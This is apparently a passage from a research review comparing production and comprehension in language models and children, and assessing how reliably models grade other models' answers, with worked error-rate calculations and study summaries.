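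Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the task. They replied that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can ever show that models lack human-like language. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify giving people and models different versions of a test.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the same sentences in two other ways. First, they paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar and checked which the model assigned a higher probability. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on every type of sentence except those with clauses nested inside one another, on which people also did poorly, scoring 47%. Second, they gave the models the exact question that people had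 answered. People had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", whereas Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely and then coded their replies. When the models had to choose between the same two answers as people, the bias towards answering yes disappeared in all but davinci2, one of the two GPT-3 models. Both GPT-3 models stayed close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

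The test with two keys is a nearly equal comparison, and its results suggest that the yes-bias came largely from the format. The near-perfect scores on matched pairs can't be compared with people's scores, because people judged the sentences one at a time. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also notes that researchers assess people's judgments by a different standard. Some of the people's answers that were marked wrong may have been right. The answer key counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it.

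Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, that models consistently gave sentences with odd meanings even lower probabilities than ungrammatical ones. This is good evidence against treating a low probability as a sign that a sentence is ungrammatical, but weaker evidence against tests that use matched pairs, where the two sentences are nearly identical and differ mainly in grammar.

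*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a third method, which is to train a simple classifier to detect grammatical sentences from a model's internal activity. The classifier did better than the model's probabilities, with and without matched pairs, and one trained only on English also worked in other languages. Models therefore seem to carry more information about grammar than can be seen in their probabilities, though these results don't show that they use it when they write or judge sentences.

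### Newer models

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 recent open models on how emphasis affects meaning. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. In each of 282 pairs, the context made one sentence better than the other. For small models, comparing the probabilities they gave the sentences worked better than asking them, as in earlier studies. But some larger models did much better when they were shown both sentences and asked to choose, and Gemma 4 31B was right 95% of the time.

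Pasternak suggests that these models rarely use capitals or bold type unless someone asks for them, so the probabilities they assign to such sentences partly reflect stylistic habit. To test this, he marked the emphasis with random symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell more for reading the probabilities. Asking models to choose was the more accurate method in 12 cases, up from 5. So reading the probabilities is not always the fairer test of what a model knows.

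Models did worst when they had to say yes or no to one sentence at a time, and with the random symbols they were close to chance. A constant bias towards yes can't explain this, because Pasternak scored each pair by whether the model leaned more towards yes for the better sentence than for the worse one, which cancels the bias out. Judging a sentence alone was probably harder because the models had nothing to compare it with.

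Models may also paraphrase a sentence before they judge it, and *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that the paraphrase often removes the feature being tested.

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 open models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, first labelled A and B and then with the labels swapped. Ten models chose the same letter in more than 95% of the pairs whichever sentence it stood for, much like a child who always points to the picture on the left. The large base model Gemma 3 12B chose the same sentence both times in only 19% of the pairs, yet it scored 85% for choosing.

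Babarytskyi and colleagues go too far in taking this as a sign that the 85% does not measure knowledge of grammar. Their score averages a model's preferences over both orders, so a pure preference for one letter would cancel out and leave the model at about 50%. The 85% suggests that Gemma did prefer the right sentence, but usually too weakly to change the letter it would have written, so its written answers alone would not have revealed the preference.

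Only four models gave answers consistent enough for Babarytskyi and colleagues to compare the two methods. The methods did not differ significantly for three of them, and for the fourth the probabilities were slightly more accurate. So the gap that Hu and Levy found may be small in models that can follow the question, though four is a small sample.

The Ukrainian study also tested the special form of a name that standard Ukrainian uses for addressing someone. Models gave this correct form a higher probability than the ordinary one in only 15% of pairs. With expressions borrowed from Russian, models usually preferred the version in usage handbooks, but for 7 of the 46 expressions they mostly preferred the borrowed one, which Ukrainians commonly use. A model's probabilities partly reflect what people often write, so a test based on them will count a preference for common usage as bad grammar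 when that usage breaks the rules.

### Which tests match?

The table pairs each of the main tests for children with the closest test for a model.

| Test for a child | Closest test for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at a named picture | Comparing the probabilities of two answers, without a question | An infant connects words with things, while a text model connects words with words |
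| Pointing to the picture that matches a sentence | Choosing the right answer from a list | The foils for models are sometimes much harder |
| Naming a picture | Answering an open question that has one right answer | A child also has to pronounce the word |
| Calling a sentence "good" or "silly" | Saying yes or no to one sentence | A child may be judging what the sentence asks for, and a model may lean towards yes |
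| Choosing the better of two descriptions | Choosing the better of two sentences | A model may answer by position |

Researchers disagree about what a model's probabilities measure. Hu and Frank treat them as a less demanding way to find out what a model knows, and say the equivalent for people might be how fast someone reacts on hearing a word. Pasternak suggests that probabilities test production and questions test comprehension, but is somewhat hesitant about applying these human terms to models.

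A test measures comprehension if the researcher fixes the sentence and offers meanings as the options, whether the model answers a question or the researcher compares probabilities. It is a limited test of production if the researcher fixes the meaning and offers sentences as the options. Pasternak's probabilities come close to this, because the context in each pair determines what the sentence has to express. Comparing "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The keys to the cabinet is" tests neither, because the researcher doesn't fix a meaning or ask for one. This comparison is closest to a judgment test, but it leaves out the question that makes judgment hard for young children.

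The looking experiments and some of the newer model tests both correct for existing preferences among the options. Bergelson and Swingley's scoring cancelled out an infant's preference for one of the pictures, and Rodriguez and colleagues' correction reduced the advantage of popular answers such as "helium".

Open-ended writing has no good match among the tests for toddlers. A child who names a picture has to express a meaning that someone else chose. A model that writes a story chooses what happens in it, so it can leave out whatever is hard for it to express, as a child can in ordinary conversation. Grading another model's answers has no match among these tests either, and is closer to the experiment in which students marked one another's grammar tests.

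The experiment in which Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts is the model experiment most like a toddler's vocabulary test, because the models had to learn new names, each question had one right answer, and the wrong answers were fairly easy to reject. The models recognised the facts before they could state them, the same order found in children. Among tests of people and models on the same material, the grammar test with two keys is the fairest, but it compares only judgment. Sieker and Zarrieß's test of the choice between "the" and "a" fairly compares a model's judgment with its own generation, because there were two options in each role.

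West and colleagues' study is a poor comparison with children, because hard wrong options and generous marking of the written answers both favour writing answers over choosing them. It is a better comparison with adults, who took the same multiple-choice tests as the models, although majority voting may have raised the adults' scores. The study is therefore weaker evidence that models reversed the order in which children learn than that they chose less accurately than adults.

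## Would a reversed order show that a model's cognition is alien?

On its own, a reversed order would be weak evidence that a model's cognition is alien, because people sometimes show reversed orders too and the test itself can cause a low score on understanding. Comparisons of how models and people learn words and interpret the same sentences give better evidence, and some show large differences.

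### Three meanings of "alien"

A model's cognition might be alien because the model learned by a different route. The routes plainly do differ to some extent. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, while developers routinely train even open models on trillions of words.

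A model might also *use a different mechanism* than people do to interpret a sentence. Or it might *fail where people would not expect*, as GPT-4 did when it miscounted the designs in its own story about house-builders.

A model could differ from people in how it learns, in its mechanisms or in its errors, and one of these differences can exist without the others. An adult who learns English from books learns it differently from a native speaker, but may make only the mistakes that people expect of a foreigner. West and colleagues suggest all three differences. They trace the Generative AI Paradox partly to training, warn that humanlike output may come from mechanisms unlike ours, and start from errors that would be surprising even in someone with no expertise.

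### The case for the inference

People usually judge understanding by what somebody produces. A teacher who reads a good essay assumes that the student understood the subject, and is usually right. If a model can write the essay without understanding the subject, the teacher's assumption fails for models, and other assumptions based on experience with people may fail too. West and colleagues therefore doubt that existing ideas of intelligence apply to AI. They also warn researchers who use models to study the human mind that similar output doesn't guarantee a similar process.

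The argument is stronger because West and colleagues propose a cause, the training objective, though they did not test it. A model learns by reproducing text, while a child learns words partly to follow what other people want. If they are right about the cause, we would expect a reversed order in a model but not in a person.

People also sometimes produce language before they understand it. Children say "her" correctly before they interpret it correctly, and linguists can derive both orders from a single ranking of constraints. Wu and Cai get different patterns of listening and speaking from one calculation. So a reversed order doesn't require a separate system for each ability, let alone an unfamiliar kind of mind. But the children's cases involve particular pronouns and sentence patterns. An adult who wrote a good news article but could not say what it reported would be much stranger than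 a four-year-old who misunderstands "her". The human exceptions weaken the inference from a reversed order to alien cognition most for small pieces of grammar and least for expert-level work, the subject of West and colleagues' hypothesis.

### Fair comparisons

A low score on a test of understanding may also be weak evidence of what a model understands. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asked how different a machine's behaviour must be from people's before researchers should conclude that the machine is unlike them. He wrote mainly about image-recognition programs. He starts from the point that different behaviour is not enough, since one person fears an insect that fascinates another and nobody concludes that their brains are built differently.

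Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced this problem. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported things to fall but lack the control to hold on to them. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar.

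Firestone describes three ways to make tests of machines fairer, each with an example:

- *Give the machine human limits.* Tiny changes to a picture, too small for people to see, can make a program mislabel it. One team looked for changes that still worked after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. Those changes also led people who saw the picture briefly to call a cat a dog.
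- *Give people the machine's limits.* Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the program's own labels, they agreed with it more often than chance.
- *Fit the task to each.* People can recognise an object from a cropped piece of a photograph until the piece gets slightly too small, and then they suddenly fail. Programs got worse gradually, which looked like a basic difference. But researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When another team chose pieces to suit the programs, the programs failed suddenly as well.

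Something similar to the last example may have happened when GPT-4 scored 19% on news summaries, since its own foils may have misled it more than they misled people. A fairer test would add foils written to mislead people and check whether human scores also fell. It would also have each person answer alone, as the model did.

Some differences between people and machines remain when the test is fair. One team trained nine image-recognition networks to classify two shapes as the same or different. The networks stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned to detect whether shapes touched. People find both tasks easy, and they chose between the same two labels as the networks, so Firestone accepts this as a deeper difference. The gap that West and colleagues found has not been scrutinized as closely.

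### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make a similar argument about language models. They say researchers readily suspect that a model's success is superficial but seldom ask the same about its failures. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, and describe three things that can make a model fail even when it has the ability.

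A difference between people and models can come from the demands of the task. In a 2022 study, people did better than models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

Another factor is how much computation a model can do before it answers. Researchers gave an experimental model a sentence about making lamps out of glow sticks and mason jars, in which the writer "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing the model preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred the right answer, "glow sticks".

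The last is interference. A small network that has learned a general method for a type of sum can still get new sums wrong because it also memorised its training examples.

The amount of computation may matter for the paradox, because a model that writes an article runs once for every token, while one that replies "B" to a multiple-choice question may run only once. This would fit one result from Mancoridis and colleagues, in which reasoning models rarely misclassified examples they had written themselves. It fits less well with another, in which a reasoning model graded its own answers no better than the other models did.

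Task demands are a weaker excuse for a model's failure here than in tests of grammar, where asking whether a sentence is grammatical adds a difficulty unrelated to the rule being tested. West and colleagues wanted to know whether models can choose and judge answers, so the difficulty of judging is part of what they measured. Only incidental features of the task, such as the order of the options, can excuse a failure.

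West and colleagues assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, and this assumption is easier to criticise. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for scoring other creatures or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related worry, that researchers may excuse people's mistakes as slips while counting every mistake a model makes against it.

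Millière and Rathkopf also reject what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the view that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds in a way people do not. A model that looked up memorised sums would not be competent at addition, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no person adds that way. They argue that human abilities are the right place to start but should not be the only standard, even though people are the one undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. If an ability were defined partly by its physical basis in people, no computer could have it, and experiments to test for it would be pointless. On this view, an alien mechanism would not show that a model fails to understand.

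### How much would a reversal prove?

A reversed order supports the conclusion that a model is alien only as far as it is likelier in an alien mind than in a humanlike one. In the form of odds,

odds of "alien" afterwards = odds of "alien" before × P(reversal | alien) ÷ P(reversal | humanlike)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test finds a reversal in 60% of alien minds and 20% of humanlike ones. Finding a reversal then triples the odds of "alien". If the test's foils were so hard that half of humanlike minds also showed a reversal, finding one would raise the odds by only a fifth (0.6 ÷ 0.5). If a reversal is evidence for "alien", its absence must be evidence against it. With the original numbers, finding no reversal would halve the odds (0.4 ÷ 0.8).

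Both probabilities are hard to estimate. The denominator requires knowing how often people who write good answers fail to understand them, which nobody seems to have measured. The numerator depends on what "alien" means. The idea of an alien mind doesn't by itself predict a reversal, since a mind unlike ours could just as well understand everything and say nothing, but West and colleagues' account of training does. How much a reversal would prove also depends on which of the four senses of "first" is meant.

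Davidson and colleagues found that all eight of their models learned to recognise facts before they could state them. The reverse order would be surprising. They cite a general result in machine learning theory that it is usually easier to learn to separate two classes than to learn to produce their members. If that explains the order, very different kinds of learner would share it, so recognising facts first does not show that a model is humanlike.

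Scoring higher on production than on comprehension is the weakest kind of reversal, because the choice of wrong options in a comprehension test and the marking of written answers can put either ability ahead. It is evidence of alien cognition only if people and models take matching tests. On matching tests, a model's low score can show directly that it fails where people do not, whatever caused the failure.

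Evidence that a model regularly produces good work it does not understand would be stronger evidence that its cognition is alien, because adults seem to do this rarely. Some people do, though, such as students with inert knowledge.

Sieker and Zarrieß tested whether judging a logic puzzle correctly predicted completing the same puzzle correctly. GPT-4o correctly completed 92% of the puzzles it had judged correctly and 14% of those it had misjudged. For OLMo-2-32B, an open model, the figures were 2% and 44%. Since GPT-4o showed a strong positive link, a weak or reversed link is not a feature of language models in general. The study did not test people on the puzzles, so it is unclear which model's pattern is closer to theirs.

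### A test with pronouns

A more direct test of whether models resemble people is to look in models for a difference between producing and interpreting language that people reliably show. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with ambiguous pronouns in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*. People's preferences differ between the two tasks, but they are not better at one than the other, because neither has a right answer.

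After "John infuriated Bill", people who continue the story tend to write about John, because he seems to be the cause. After "John praised Bill", they tend to write about Bill. If the next sentence already begins with "He", the verb still affects whom people take "He" to mean, but they choose John more often after both verbs. Psychologists have found this extra preference for the subject in English, Mandarin, German and Catalan.

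The usual explanation is that listeners consider why the speaker used a pronoun. Speakers use "he" more readily for the subject of the previous sentence. Suppose that after "John praised Bill" only 30% of continuations are about John, but speakers call John "he" 80% of the time and Bill "he" 40% of the time (these numbers are invented). A listener who hears "he" should then think of John with probability

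(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 46%

A language model computes the probability of the next token in both tasks, so it is not obvious that it would treat them differently. The probability it gives "he" doesn't show whom it would mean, so Lam and colleagues had to ask. They tested four models on 271 verbs and asked in four ways. In the first three, a model chose between the subject and the object, continued the text, or answered yes or no to whether the subject came next (or was the person the pronoun meant). In the fourth, the researchers measured the probability of "yes".

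Only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and question showed the human difference between the tasks. Qwen2.5-32B never showed it. The difference was close in size to the human one only when Llama-3.3-70B answered yes or no. The table compares Llama-3.3-70B's preferences, in percentage points, with those of people in a 2014 study.

| | People | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra preference for the subject when interpreting "he", after verbs like "infuriated" | 16.8 | 20.8 |
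| The same, after verbs like "praised" | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Effect of the verb when choosing whom to mention next | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Effect of the verb when interpreting "he" | 28.8 | 9.2 |

Even the best-matching model reproduced the difference between the tasks but responded much less to the verb. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the larger Llama model, which suggests that size helps.

People show this pattern so consistently that a model's failure to show it should be much more likely if the model is unlike people. Such a failure is therefore better evidence than a reversed order, though it has weaknesses. Lam and colleagues took each model's single most likely reply, so a model that leaned slightly towards John on every item would have chosen him every time, whereas the human percentages come from many people. Using the probability of "yes" should avoid this problem, but the results matched people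 no better. The "production" task was also mostly a question about what would come next. When models continued the text, as people had, they generally resembled people least. Since the result depended so much on the wording, it is better evidence that these models' preferences are unstable than of how they process pronouns.

### Do models learn in the same order as children?

For *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on the same text from different random starting points. Throughout training, they tested the copies on 96 sets of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They compared three skills with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children used simple sentences first, then questions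 such as "What does a cow say?", and finally relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". In 46 of the 48 copies, the matching skills appeared in the same order.

Evanson and colleagues calculated that chance would almost never produce this match, since three skills can be learned in six orders and 46 copies agreed. But the copies shared a design and a training text, and they tended to learn the whole set of tests in a similar order. It is more accurate to treat them as one learner, which would match the children's order by luck about one time in six. The tests also differed, since the children had to use a structure in their own speech, while the models only had to prefer the right form of a verb, which is closer to judgment than to production. For relative clauses, the copies used the shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun, and they did no better than chance when that gave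 the wrong answer.

Later studies that tested models at successive points in training found more mixed results. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that two families of open models learned the structure of words well before their representations of meaning settled. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) instead reports that models learned verb meanings while their syntax was still near chance, and that this lead was largest in models trained on speech to children. The two studies measured different things, but the effect of training text in the second suggests that the order of learning is poor evidence about the kind of mind a model has.

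Fluent writing may also develop at a different time from other abilities. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a model began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, its internal activity began to predict activity in one half of people's brains better than in the other. Its scores on common sense and school mathematics did not follow that pattern. This fits West and colleagues' idea that fluency and understanding can be separate in a model, though well-formed prose is a much lower standard than the expert-level work in their hypothesis.

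*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "striking parallels" between models and children. One of its examples comes from studies that asked trained models to speak like children of different ages. The models' language became more complex as the age went up, which shows what they had learned about how children talk but not how they themselves learned. A more relevant example is that models in training moved from features of language found in children's brains to features found only in adults' brains.

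### Learning words faster and faster

Frank's study gives the clearest evidence of a different route. He analysed parents' repeated reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to a power, κ:

odds of saying the word ∝ (age)^κ

If κ is 1, each extra month of listening counts as much as the last. Frank estimated that κ is between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 9% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months is about 12% with κ at 1 and about 70% with κ at 11. Frank illustrates this with a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

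Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly the models learned to predict each word and found a κ of about 1, meaning that more data helped at a constant rate and the models did not get better at learning with training.

Children's word learning may speed up because their memory and attention mature, or because the words they already know help them work out new ones. Parents' reports of spoken words also partly reflect how well a child can talk, as Frank acknowledges, so some of the acceleration may come from better speech rather than faster word learning. Repeating the analysis on words children understand would help separate the two. The models were also small and old in design. Frank notes that models can learn from a prompt, but typically only after training on vastly more data than children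 receive. He adds that quick learning of words from a few examples may come from meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly, rather than from pretraining.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that the order in which models learned words did not help predict when children learn them, once the researchers accounted for the words' frequency, concreteness, and part of speech. The researchers also trained models on the language that individual children heard. These models showed a small advantage in distinguishing the words that each of 20 children could say from those the child could not. But a predictor based only on word frequency did slightly better, and the models' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for frequency.

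## Does the order matter for trusting a model as an evaluator?

The order in which a model learned to write and to judge answers matters little when researchers can measure how well it judges them. If a grader accepts 93% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones, its users know how often it errs. The order could matter when nobody can measure those rates, because people then have to estimate them from what they know about how models learn.

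### What an evaluator has to do

An evaluator has to accept good work and reject bad work. If it supervises a more capable model, it also has to do this for work it could not have produced itself.

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory over long tasks, used the open model Qwen3-32B as the grader and compared its verdicts on 300 of GPT-5.2's answers with labels from people. The published figures imply that the grader accepted 190 of the 205 right answers and rejected 88 of the 95 wrong ones, about 93% of each. Qwen3-32B is much weaker than GPT-5.2, so a model can sometimes grade a stronger model's work. But the people had a reference answer for every question, and the grader probably did too, in which case it mostly had to compare two answers.

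Even if an evaluator's error rates stay the same, the answers it accepts are less likely to be right on harder work, because fewer of the answers it sees are right. Suppose it always accepts 93% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers it sees are right, about 98% of those it accepts are right. If the questions are so hard that only 5% of the answers are right, about 41% of those it accepts are right. The evaluator's error rates would probably also get worse on harder questions.

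Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them when they only want an average score. If *p* is the share of a model's answers that are right, then

share accepted = p × (acceptance rate for right answers) + (1 − p) × (acceptance rate for wrong answers)

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and it accepts 73% of a model's answers, then 60% of the model's answers are right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the two rates in a more elaborate estimate, and reports that most evaluations treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. Correcting for these rates doesn't show which answers are right, which developers need to know when they train a model on the judge's verdicts.

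### Can a judge grade questions it cannot answer?

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full answers, taking about an hour on each. Six models answered these questions and 40 others on mathematics and reasoning, and people marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one.

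The researchers measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means the judge did no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table splits each judge's results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no answer key | Questions it could not answer, no answer key | Same questions, with its own answer as the key | Same questions, with an expert's answer as the key |
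|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Four of the five judges had a limited ability to recognise right answers that they could not produce. If a judge always made a choice, a κ of 0.30 would mean picking the right answer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

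One of the questions shows why a judge fails on questions it can't answer. On 1 April 2023 Abigail leases telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 at once and owes two later payments of $9,000 each. The task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. The expense is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total for 24 months. A judge that counts only what Abigail paid that year would answer $3,000, so it would approve another model's $3,000 and reject the correct $7,875.

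The judges mainly lacked knowledge of the right answer, since an expert's answer restored most of the agreement. The questions they couldn't answer are probably also harder in general, and answers to them may be harder to mark. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, keys that GPT-4o had written and people had verified worked nearly as well as the experts' keys (0.61 against 0.69). Keys that people had deliberately made wrong gave 0.21, worse than no key (0.46). Wrong keys are a practical risk because developers often let a model write the answer key. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 keys that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

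*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, appears to show an even stronger link between answering and judging, but part of that link comes from how the judges were scored. On a broad set of hard multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 35 on the rest. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, and F1 falls when few of the candidate answers are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever the question. Its F1 is 0.90 if 80% of the candidates are right and 0.58 if 25% are. Questions that one model gets wrong are often questions that other models get wrong too, so part of the drop from 91 to 35 comes from having fewer right answers among the candidates.

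Lin and colleagues recognised this and measured the link again while holding constant whether the judged answer was right. The correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Their conclusion that the two abilities are largely independent is too strong, because two yes/no measures with different averages can't correlate perfectly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and judges 70% of answers correctly can reach a correlation of at most about 0.5, even if it never judges correctly on a question it can't answer. Krumdick and colleagues' results avoid the problem with F1, because every pair of answers contained one right and one wrong answer, and they show a clear link for all five judges.

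Being able to answer a question does not guarantee judging answers to it well either. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of answers. The models misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve, where guessing would misjudge half. When the prompt included the right answer, every model judged about 95% of the pairs correctly. The researchers traced the gap to models solving problems less well when their task is to judge. They then trained a small model to solve each problem before judging it, and rewarded it for both the solution and the verdict. Its average accuracy on four tests of judging rose from 67% to 73%.

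Solving first helps only if the solution is usually right. Lin and colleagues also had judges use their own answers as the key, and on the multiple-choice questions this improved judging only for models that answered more than half of them correctly. It also raised the correlation between how well models answered and how well they judged by 0.35 on average, which was almost inevitable because a judge that marks by its own answer is right mainly when that answer is right.

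Oh and colleagues examined how models graded correct answers to trivia questions that the models themselves had got wrong. GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 such answers (78%), GPT-3.5 118 of 161 (73%) and PaLM-2 296 of 332 (89%). The rates for GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 are not evidence of recognition, because both models accepted most wrong answers too. GPT-4 rejected most wrong answers, so it probably did recognise some answers that it could not recall, though 45 is a small sample. The graders could also reply "I don't know". Doing so when unsure would make them easier to trust, but they mostly did not. When they graded answers from Vicuna, the weakest model in the study, GPT-4 gave this reply 11.8% of the time and the other two less than 0.5%.

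### When a model agrees with itself

Many AI agents now check their own work. For example, a coding agent may write a change to a program and then review it. This seems to require the model to apply the same standard when it writes and when it reviews. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often models do this by testing 10 models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction, in 3,951 trials.

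In each trial, a model produced something with a specified property and then, in a separate query, judged whether its output had that property. One test had the model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example, listed its attributes, and later denied that the example had all of them. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 and GPT-4o were consistent almost every time on several tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less consistent on closely related ones.

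Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a collection that doctors had validated. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a standard test of medical knowledge. They estimate that a model whose consistency score is 0.2 higher has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

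A simple explanation is that a consistent model makes the same mistake twice. A medical assistant that doesn't know a symptom calls for an ambulance will leave out that warning, then approve the advice without it. Suppose a model's advice is wrong 10% of the time. A reviewer with different blind spots that catches four errors in five would let through mistakes in 2% of the advice, while one that shares all the model's blind spots would let through the full 10%.

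The study measured how often models repeated the mistakes, not whether their own reviews would have caught them, so it did not test this explanation. The result also rests on differences between only ten models, although there were 440 pairs of model and medical concept. When the researchers allowed for this, the association was still significant, but less strongly (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept, so a user can't locate a model's likely mistakes by checking where it agrees with itself. Some models may also score as consistent because they tend to say yes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

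Much of the association came from one of the twelve tests, which measured whether a model would write, and then endorse, a right answer with an incomplete explanation. Many of the medical mistakes were similar, with advice that was broadly right but omitted a warning or a next step. The association may therefore mostly reflect tolerance for incomplete work.

Greater agreement can come with greater accuracy. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca on the cases where its writing and checking agreed, and it became more accurate at both. Training that removes random inconsistency can make a model more accurate, but when finished models are compared, those with the greatest agreement may mainly be ones with stable but mistaken beliefs.

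### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Krumdick and colleagues found that language models acting as judges marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than they did other models' wrong answers. The difference was largest when a judge had no answer key or used its own answer as the key, and it shrank when the judge had an expert's key.

A judge may approve its own wrong answers more often than other models' because they match its beliefs more often, not because it prefers a familiar style. For example, a judge that believes Abigail's expense is $3,000 will write that figure in its own answer and approve it in any model's answer.

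The newest evidence is more reassuring, at least for factual answers. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus to judge ten models, including itself, and two other judges re-marked all 16,800 answers. Qwen3.6-Plus showed no significant bias towards itself or the rest of the Qwen family. Its estimated bias towards itself was positive when compared with one of the other judges and negative when compared with the other. Its marks also nearly matched those of a program with fixed rules, with overall accuracy at 47.3% and 46.8% respectively. A judge has little room for favouritism when a rule can settle whether an answer is right. Comparing the three judges would not have revealed a preference they all shared, but the comparison with the rules should have.

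Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges, some of them in juries of repeated votes by the same model. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The paper concludes that larger juries barely help because the votes share errors. Qwen3-1.7B is a poor illustration of this, because it is right less than half the time, and a majority of three independent votes would lower its accuracy to about 44%. But the conclusion is plausible for better judges too, since asking the same model again can't correct something it consistently gets wrong.

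The same study found that stronger models were less biased as judges, but still showed some bias. When the two answers swapped places, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time and the stronger MiniMax models 12% to 15%. Padding an answer with empty text misled Qwen3-1.7B about 55% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13%.

### The case for testing every evaluator

One view is that we can't infer that a model judges well from the fact that it writes well, so developers have to validate each evaluator on the work it will judge.

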